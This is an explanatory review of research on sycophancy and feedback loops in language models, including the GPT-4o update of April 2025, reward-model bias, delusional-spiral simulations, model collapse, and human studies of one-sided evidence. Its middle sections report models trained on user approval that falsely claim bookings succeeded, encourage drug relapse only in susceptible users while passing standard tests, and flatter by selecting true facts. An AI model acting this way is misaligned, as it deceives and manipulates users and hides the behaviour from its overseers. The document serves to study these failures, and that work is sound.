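The example assumes that every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.5 more than every correction, that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real systems only approximate these conditions, and the penalty weight of 0.1 is illustrative. In practice, scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that when training is light, the difference between the two groups' average scores determines whether the assistant becomes more or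 less sycophantic. When training is strong, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the assistant more sycophantic even if corrections score higher on average.

### What raters and reward models prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public collection of raters' choices between pairs of answers. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. An effect of that size can still matter, because a 56% preference corresponds to a score difference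 of about 0.24, which would raise agreement from 10% to 55% in the example with a penalty weight of 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers who could not look anything up also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually convincing because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

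Optimizing for this reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made an assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But during its full training, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what they liked. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so preference training cannot be its only cause.

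Newer reward models also favor agreeing with a mistaken user on some questions and correcting the user on others. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia had public reward models score answers to factual questions on which the user was wrong, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per question. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as their theory predicts.

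In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) traced the preference for agreeable answers back to three collections of people's choices and checked whether the user had been right. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
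|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, recruited for their diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons where people chose the more agreeable answer, the user was right, so much of the overall preference for agreement is harmless. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the collections. The large difference between the collections on wrong moral claims suggests that the choice of raters and their instructions matter, although the collections also contain different messages and answers.

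Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia expect shared mistakes to have the strongest effect when the same person writes the message and rates the answers, as when a ChatGPT user clicks thumbs up or down. They have not tested this. Adding more raters would not necessarily help, because people who work under the same conditions may share a bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that the usual quality check, which measures agreement between raters, would miss such a bias.

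Replacing raters with a language model can reintroduce the bias if the written scoring criteria reward it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with 20 such rules, and again with 20 that rewarded the opposite. The model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases after the first kind of training and 36.9% after the second. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to almost 3 after 1,000. But the researchers had picked values likely to cause problems, and 20 values picked at random produced gaps in both directions.

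### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

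To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.2 above agreement. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training cuts agreement from 10% to 1.5%. If a new thumbs signal then scores agreement 0.3 higher than corrections, the combined difference becomes 0.1 in favour of agreement, and training from the same starting point raises agreement to 23%. Even a small thumbs signal can have this effect if it outweighs whatever was discouraging agreement.

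OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. That response was weak evidence of quality, because the trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks that the update had trained the model to earn. Counting the trial as an independent check would be a form of correlation neglect.

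By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

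In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with advice that users come to regret. It would help less in the sweetener example, because the shopper may never find out whether the assistant was right. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so it remains unknown how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal.

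### Models that learn which users to mislead

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour towards users in general, which made the problem easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already produced a version of the problem that would be harder to detect, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated users disliked hearing about the error and could not see the tool, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

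In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs. Only 2% of them rated answers that encouraged it higher, and background descriptions in their messages marked these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It learned to do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups. This fits the formula for preference training, which applies to each message separately. If recognisable users prefer a harmful answer, the model can still learn to give it to them when everyone else prefers appropriate advice.

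Standard tests did not detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on such tests, which could give developers false confidence.

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about whether a booking had succeeded, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. The filter could recognise a false statement more easily than a misleading choice of what to mention.

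The users in these experiments were language models, some of which gave exaggerated ratings, and the researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. The experiments show that training can produce this behaviour in a small model, but not how often it occurs in commercial ones. The GPT-4o episode has since supported the broader concern about training on approval. OpenAI's account doesn't mention differences between susceptible users and others, so it isn't evidence for or against the finding about targeting.

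### Corrections the model could not make alone

Users also notice mistakes. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much users' comments help. They inserted errors, such as reversed cause and effect, into good answers to 500 hard questions, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the answers with different amounts of feedback.

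| What the model was told | Errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 86.3% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% |

The rows for partial feedback come from a smaller sample. In 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

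The real conversations give weaker evidence for two reasons. The judge checked whether the new answer did what the user had asked, so an answer that did so would count as a success even if the user was wrong. People's verdicts on a sample of these conversations also agreed only weakly with the judge's, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement was 0.81 on the inserted errors, where the feedback was known to be correct.

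Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the answers revised with and without feedback. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed an inserted error, this judge preferred it 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 81% for Qwen3-8B's. In the real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge could also declare a tie, so 50% is not the level of chance, but it often missed a real improvement. A developer who replaced users' comments with an AI judge to avoid sycophancy would therefore lose some useful corrections. The experiment covers revisions of single answers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the same benefit in training but did not test it.

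### What a reaction can reveal

A user's reaction is evidence about an answer only if she would have reacted differently to a worse one. If an assistant orders a shopper the wrong yoghurt, she can see the mistake when it arrives. If it wrongly tells her that a sweetener is safe, she may thank it as warmly as she would for a correct answer, in which case her thanks have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence either way. Approval can even count slightly against an answer. If she thanks the assistant for 80% of wrong answers that agree with her and 60% of correct ones that don't, her thanks multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 0.75.

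A specific correction gives the developer more information than a click. If the shopper replies that the assistant confused two sweeteners, someone can check the claim without knowing whether she liked the answer. But some corrections are matters of taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a change that would spoil the recipe for other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to keep only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model kept 47.9% of the feedback, and a human annotator agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample. This filter excludes personal preferences, but it does not establish that the remaining corrections are right.

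### Filters against polite thanks

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions for weeks. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, Kongsilp trained it to imitate the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp compared several judges, including three versions of a filter that read the user's reaction but never saw the result. The first two decided directly whether the reaction was favourable. The third first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and discarded the reaction if not.

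The table gives average scores out of 100 on new shopping tasks after 14 days. The model started at about 13.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Users who reacted plainly to the result | Users who were sometimes polite or vague |
|---|---|---|
| The true result | 62 to 63 | 62 to 63 |
| The model's own judgement, after reading the reaction | 16 to 23 | 15 to 19 |
| First filter | 40 | Not tested |
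| Second filter | Not tested | 23 |
| Third filter | Not tested | 45 |

In a year-long test, the run that learned from the model's own judgement peaked at a score of 52 around day 6 but ended at 5, while the run that learned from true results ended at 61.

The second filter's average is misleading because two of its five runs reached 55 and 57, close to the runs that learned from true results, while the other three collapsed after the first night. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper warmly thanked it for trying and left. The filter gave this reaction its top score, so the model learned from a failure. Each collapse followed one to three such mistakes on the first night.

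Asking for a clear verdict reduced these errors. On the same recorded reactions, the second filter accepted 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, while the third accepted 1.0%. The third filter also rejected more real approval, accepting 59% of plain statements that a result was fine, compared with 70% for the second. Kongsilp had designed the third filter after seeing the second filter fail, and its instructions included an example almost identical to the shopper's thanks, so it might do worse with unfamiliar kinds of politeness.

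Four of the five runs with the third filter scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp attributes the decline to too few lessons. False approval does not explain it, because almost all the lessons in these runs came from real successes. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons usually ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Training mainly changed how often the model completed a purchase, and the products it bought matched the requests no better afterwards. The results may not extend to larger models or to tasks that require more judgement.

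The filter also could not supply information that the user lacked. In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The third filter classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the assistant for.

Other proposals change the scores or the data. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making agreement more common, but they have not tested it in a full training run. In the example of the shopper, subtracting 0.5 from the score of each agreeing answer would keep agreement at 10%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how often preference data reward agreement with false claims and reweighting the data accordingly, but they have not tested this. Both methods require the developer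 to know when the user is wrong. The developer can look up a booking in a database, but someone has to assess the studies on the sweetener.

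## When the system's answers return as its inputs

In preference training, users' ratings shape the next model, which then answers the same users. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's output changes its next input. A conversation is a smaller loop, because what the user writes next depends on the last reply. The web is a larger one, because people publish AI-written text that later appears in search results and training data.

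A loop's gain is the factor by which a change grows or shrinks on each trip around it. Suppose an assistant overstates the sweetener's risk by one point. With a gain of 0.5, the first trip adds half a point and the next a quarter, and the total error approaches two points. For any gain g below 1, the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − g) times the original error, so with a gain of 0.9 the additions die out, but the error still ends up ten times as large. With a gain of 1.1, each trip adds more than the last, and the error grows until something outside the loop stops it. The effects of a loop's steps multiply, so weakening any one step weakens the whole loop.

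### One user and one chatbot

A simulation by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, shows how agreement could lead a careful reasoner to a confident false belief. It concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether the sweetener is safe. Suppose that it is, and that the user starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

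1. The user states a view. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the sweetener is safe, she says "safe" 70% of the time and "dangerous" otherwise.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each favours safety with probability 3/5 if the sweetener is safe and 2/5 if it isn't.
3. The chatbot chooses its reply. With probability π it flatters, making whichever claim best supports the view she has just stated, true or false. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
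4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and her new belief determines what she is likely to say next.

The user assumes that the chatbot never flatters, so each favourable report multiplies her odds that the sweetener is safe by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure that it is dangerous once she has seen 12 more unfavourable reports than favourable ones. Chandra and colleagues count this as a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 conversations for each of 11 values of π.

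An impartial chatbot has a (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, chance of causing a spiral, even with no limit on the number of rounds. The rate of spirals rose with π and reached 50% when the chatbot always flattered, because its replies then contained no information about the sweetener. To separate the effect of flattery from that of falsehood, the researchers also tested a chatbot that made random claims. It misled users too, but less often at every setting, because its errors did not depend on what the user had said.

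### Truthful flattery and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to reporting facts, like an assistant that cites real sources but has learned to seek approval. Spirals became rarer, but even when this factual chatbot flattered only 10% of the time, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial one.

A truthful chatbot can flatter a user by choosing facts that agree with her whenever it has them. In this example, it has an unfavourable fact to offer 64% of the time when she says "dangerous", and a favourable one 84% of the time when she says "safe". When she thinks both equally likely, 60% of its reports are favourable, the same as from an impartial chatbot. But as she grows more doubtful, she voices more doubts and the chatbot confirms more of them. Once her belief in safety falls below about 29%, most of the reports she receives are unfavourable,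 though all are true. Three more unfavourable reports than favourable ones are enough to bring her below that level. With no limit on the number of rounds, about 15% of such users would eventually become 99% sure of the false answer, "dangerous".

The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her but not how often, so she estimates the flattery rate π from its replies while also judging the sweetener. She spiralled far less than the unaware user. With a chatbot that could fabricate claims, her rate of spiralling exceeded the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, then fell, because constant flattery is easy to notice. With a truthful chatbot, it exceeded the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful chatbot misled this user more often than the fabricating one, and Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when it uses selected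 truths than when it uses inventions.

Bayes' rule keeps the informed user's remaining risk small. A reasoner who starts at even odds and understands her source correctly becomes 99% certain of a falsehood in at most one of every 99 conversations on average. The informed user understands everything about the chatbot except its rate of flattery. Averaged over all the rates she considers equally likely, her risk of spiraling is therefore at most about 1% per conversation, though it can be higher at particular rates. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

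The unaware user calculates perfectly, but she wrongly assumes that the chatbot reports facts at random, so she commits selection neglect in every round. In the simulation, neither user has another source of information, and the chatbot never runs out of new, independent facts. A real shopper could ask a doctor or lose interest, and a real chatbot would start to repeat itself. Chandra and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that limit applies only to people who are equally isolated. In their own tests, the rates were lower when users started with more confidence in the truth.

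The simulation involved no people, and the evidence from real users consists of individual cases. Chandra and colleagues cite almost 300 cases, documented by the Human Line Project, in which people became sure of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. In two of these cases, transcripts show that the users came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them but continued anyway. The cases have no comparison group, so they can't show how often this happens or whether the same people would have formed these beliefs without a chatbot.

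Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, give a condition for when this kind of loop dies out. In the simplest version of their model, where the user is equally inclined to either view,

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H)

H is the log odds the user gives the false view. The gain a is how strongly the chatbot echoes her multiplied by how much she likes flattery, and r measures how readily she returns to doubt on her own. The function sinh(H) is close to H for a slight lean and grows much faster for a strong one. A slight lean therefore fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, it grows until she is about 90% confident of one view or the other.

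In this model, strong evidence from outside the conversation can reverse a settled belief. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest testing a chatbot by opening several separate conversations from a nearly neutral position, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest. If the evidence the chatbot offers follows the lean each time, it may be sycophantic. The researchers did not measure a or r in real users, so nobody can yet say which side of the threshold a given person and chatbot are on.

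### Many users and one model

People who never talk to each other can still share errors through an AI system that learns from all of them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this could make a whole population settle on a false belief that later evidence hardly changes. In the paper's mathematical model, each user keeps taking noisy measurements of some unknown quantity and combines them with the AI system's estimate. The system combines the users' estimates and sends the result back. In every round, users commit correlation neglect by treating this result as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier opinions.

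Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the system gives each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the system's. The left side is the loop's gain. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, it is exactly 1. Above that, double-counted confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so the early estimates soon outweigh anything the users measure later. At 1 or below, everyone converges on the truth.

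Two details make the result less alarming. First, a "false" value is any value other than the exact truth, and the pooled early estimates of 100 people may already be close to the truth. The group would then hold a slightly wrong belief with far too much confidence. Second, the condition for lock-in assumes that the system adds up its users' confidence. If it divided a fixed amount of trust among them, so that λ₁ was 1/100, the gain would equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight when the group is larger.

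They also simulated the process with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. It played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, while another copy played an authority that read and summarized all their statements. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. In one case, a population split between two camps had almost all gathered around one view after 200 rounds. But the simulated people received no new evidence and were told how much to trust the authority, so the convergence may be weak evidence about real people.

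Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They measured the diversity of the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after all three model updates they could study, although the result for one update depended on the measure. Among the most active users, all six versions of the analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant.

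This fits a loop in which new models learn from users and then narrow what users write about. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. An update can change a model in many ways besides adding recent human text, and people may have started using the new version for different tasks. The data also cover only which subjects people raised, so they can't show whether anyone believed anything false.

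### A summary of everyone's opinions

Suppose an AI system regularly summarises what people think and everyone reads the summary. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, ask whether this brings people closer to what all their evidence supports. In their model, each person starts with one piece of private evidence and afterwards only averages the opinions of others. The summary a and each person's belief p change as follows:

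new a = ρ × old a + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

new p = (1 − β) × average belief of the people she listens to + β × old a

When ρ is low, the summary updates quickly because little of the old one is kept each round. β is how much the person relies on the summary. Everyone eventually agrees, and the researchers compare this consensus with the simple average of the original evidence.

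When a majority is twice the size of a minority and links within a group are ten times as likely as links across groups, a minority member gives the majority 17% of her attention, while a majority member gives the minority 5%. Without a summary, the majority's evidence gets 78% of the weight in the consensus instead of its fair share of 67%. The table applies the researchers' formula to this case, with a summary that weights the two groups fairly.

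| Summary | Weight of the majority's evidence if both groups give the summary 20% of their attention | Weight if the minority gives it 50% and the majority 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 78% |
| Fast (ρ = 0.1) | 72% | 85% |
| Slow (ρ = 0.99) | 67% | 69% |

Even the fast summary helps when both groups rely on it equally, but it does harm when the minority relies on it more. Minority members then replace half of what they hear from others with the summary, so their own evidence circulates less, while majority members keep reinforcing each other. The fast summary soon reflects mostly majority opinion and passes that opinion back to the minority. The slow summary still consists largely of what people thought before anyone had read it.

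Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for strongly divided groups. If updating is faster than a certain threshold, practically no choice of weights improves the consensus across the whole range of segregation and reliance they consider, whereas some choices do if it is slower. Fast updating can still help in a particular population, but a developer who doesn't know how people are connected, or which of them rely most on the summary, has practically no choice of weights that is sure to help.

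Changing the weights is not a simple remedy either. When both groups rely on the summary equally, giving the minority extra weight helps only if segregation is moderate and reliance is low. Using a separate summary for each topic was always better than having no summary, but each one drew only on people with first-hand information, so a developer would have to know who those people were.

The model leaves out the main advantage of speed. In the model, the truth never changes and nobody receives new evidence after the start, so a slow summary is never out of date. In practice, if a regulator withdrew its approval of the sweetener, a slow summary would still contain the old opinion.

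### People who learn a model's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested several steps of such a loop on people. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" slightly more than half the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, then had 50 new people judge each group before and after seeing the network's judgement. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with people in place of the network.

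| Stage | "More sad" answers with the network | "More sad" answers with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First participants | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people trained on those answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants, before seeing others' answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants, while seeing others' answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

In the last block of trials with the network, the new participants' first answers were "more sad" 61.4% of the time. They gave these answers before seeing the network's judgement of the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

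The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced that tilt. When they trained it on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time, because the faces didn't predict the label and the best guess was always the more common one.

People also deferred more to answers they thought came from a machine. They changed their own answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 17% when the researchers described the same network as a person. They changed it in 32% of disagreements with human answers labeled as AI, compared with 11% when human answers were correctly labeled.

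A loop can also make people's judgments more accurate. In another task, participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right, and an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced them just as strongly, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

Glickman and Sharot then used a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, which showed White men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After viewing such pictures, participants chose a White man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell slightly.

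These experiments show that bias can pass from people to a model and from the model to other people. They don't demonstrate the full loop, because the researchers did not train a new network on responses from the people the first one had biased. The researchers also don't know how long the bias lasted. Participants in the face and dot tasks learned the bias even though they could earn a small bonus for performing well.

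### Machine-written pages in search and training

Once published, a model's answers can return to it through search or training. If an assistant wrongly tells three bloggers that the sweetener is dangerous and they publish the claim, a search the following week may find three articles that look like independent sources. Retrievers trained on relevance labels may rank those articles above human-written text. Some systems already cite Grokipedia articles, which are written by another model. The return through training takes longer, because a developer must first collect the articles and train a later model on them.

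The training route can lead to what *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) calls model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and gradually loses touch with the original data. Rare material disappears first. Suppose a warning about high doses appears in one of every 1,000 pages a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the warning. If none does, and the next model learns from nothing else, the warning is lost to all later models. Random sampling errors therefore skew what models learn, because they remove rare findings far more often than common ones.

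Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a very small language model. They trained each new generation of the model on encyclopedia text that the previous one had written, and the model became worse at predicting the original articles. When they kept a random 10% of the original data at every generation, performance declined only slightly.

Later work focused on this protection. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when machine-written data was added to the original data instead of replacing it. If each generation adds as much text as the original collection, the originals make up only a tenth of the total after nine generations, but they still contain the warning. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted even with mixed data, and suggests that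 developers may need to add fresh human data in each round. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists both keeping old data and adding new real data as remedies, though neither would correct a skew in the original text.

Users' choices can strengthen or weaken this loop. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a model in which people with fairly common tastes accept an AI system's standard output because correcting it takes effort. Developers train the next system on that output, which makes it harder to steer away from the average, so more people give up trying. But people with unusual tastes may write more detailed requests or stop using the system, which puts variety back into the data. Diversity can then fall and recover in cycles. Making a system easier to steer weakens the loop.

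Accurate systems could also reduce the supply of new human knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who put less effort into learning when good personal advice is available. If the advice is accurate enough and they cut their effort sharply enough in response, their shared general knowledge eventually disappears. This is a theoretical possibility that depends on how much effort people actually give up.

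### Loops in commercial products

The best-documented case of a loop in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which users' approval influenced both the training and the decision to release. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, so the loop completed only one cycle and nobody observed whether repeated training would have increased the flattery. The evidence on machine-written text is weaker. AI systems cite pages that other models wrote, but researchers ran the model-collapse experiments in laboratories, where they controlled what each generation learned from.

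Qiu and colleagues point out that companies with their own chatbots could run much better tests. A company could give an updated model to a random half of its users, keep the other half on the old one, and compare what the two groups write over the following months. Outside researchers could run a similar test with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers. To test the whole loop, someone would also have to train a separate model on each group's writing and measure whether the difference between the groups grew.

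## How people judge when their information is restricted, and how AI systems compare

People make many of the same errors with selected evidence as language models do. Psychologists and economists have measured these errors by giving people one side of a case, hiding part of a sample, or changing what people read and watch for months.

### One side of a court case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students six short legal cases. In one, a union official insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor of a drugstore, as he had done for years, and the manager had him arrested for trespassing. The official sued for false arrest. Some students read the background and one side's arguments, and others read both sides. All the students estimated how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, voted for the plaintiff.

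The students who read one side gave estimates that leaned towards it, despite conditions that should have helped them correct for what was missing. In each case, the instructions included a reminder that the jurors had seen more. Neither side's arguments added any facts to the background, and the students had no stake in the outcome. The lean was larger among 203 other students who watched actors argue two of the cases on film, for nearly four minutes a side.

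| Arguments the students had received | Estimated votes for the plaintiff, written cases | Estimated votes for the plaintiff, filmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
| Both sides' | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. Those who knew only one side gave narrower ranges than those who knew both, averaging 10.4 votes instead of 11.1 in the written cases and 7.9 instead of 8.6 in the filmed ones. Their ranges should have been wider, because they had an extra reason to be unsure and their estimates were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that confidence depends on how consistent the available information is, and one side's story is more consistent than two opposing stories.

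Asking people to consider the arguments they had not seen reduced the bias. In a further experiment with 149 students, half first rated whether the unseen arguments would be stronger or weaker than the ones they had read. The gap between those who read the plaintiff's side and those who read the defendant's fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7, although nobody received new evidence. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so their bias came more from failing to think about the other side than from dismissing it.

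### Hidden numbers and shared sources

The experiments on selection neglect and correlation neglect point to the same cause. In Enke's number task, the computer hid some of the numbers that contradicted a participant's first guess. A control group saw the same visible numbers plus a stand-in (70 or 130) for each hidden one, so both groups had the same information. The control group's answers were close to Bayesian. The participants who had to remember the hidden numbers for themselves showed an average neglect of 0.49, where 0 means full correction and 1 means none.

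Participants varied widely around that average. Across three versions of the task, 60% usually either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce neglect, but an on-screen reminder about the hidden numbers cut it by about half. Harder arithmetic increased neglect, even when working out the hidden number was no harder. Many people also averaged only the visible numbers when the computer had hidden four of eight at random. Difficulty working out what the selector had done therefore cannot fully explain the neglect, because random hiding didn't require that step.

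Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found selection neglect in an investment game in which players learned from other people's outcomes. The neglect was worse when the other players were more sophisticated. This would make sense if skilful investors avoid more of the bad projects, because the outcomes players see would then be better than those of investments in general.

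Enke and Zimmermann tested for correlation neglect by comparing people who saw four independent estimates with people who saw one estimate and three averages that each included it. The groups' answers differed significantly in nine of ten tasks. They report a median neglect of 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the group that saw independent estimates. Tripling the pay made people work longer, but the median was still 0.65.

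But median neglect was zero when there was only one estimate and one average. Most people also answered correctly when the experiment alternated between the two kinds of information, which drew their attention to the overlap. They could do the arithmetic once they noticed it was needed. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, many models gave extra weight to a table that appeared twice, even though that overlap is much easier to spot. Nobody gave that task to people, so these results don't show that people are better at accounting for overlap.

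### Half the information feels like enough

The students in the courtroom experiment knew they were missing information, but people often don't. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 American adults whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. The others read the neutral point and the arguments on only one side, and weren't told that there were more.

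| Arguments read | Recommended merging |
|---|---|
| For merging only | About 88% |
| Both sides | 55% |
| Against merging only | About 23% |

People given half the arguments rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence to decide as highly as the control group did. They were also more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

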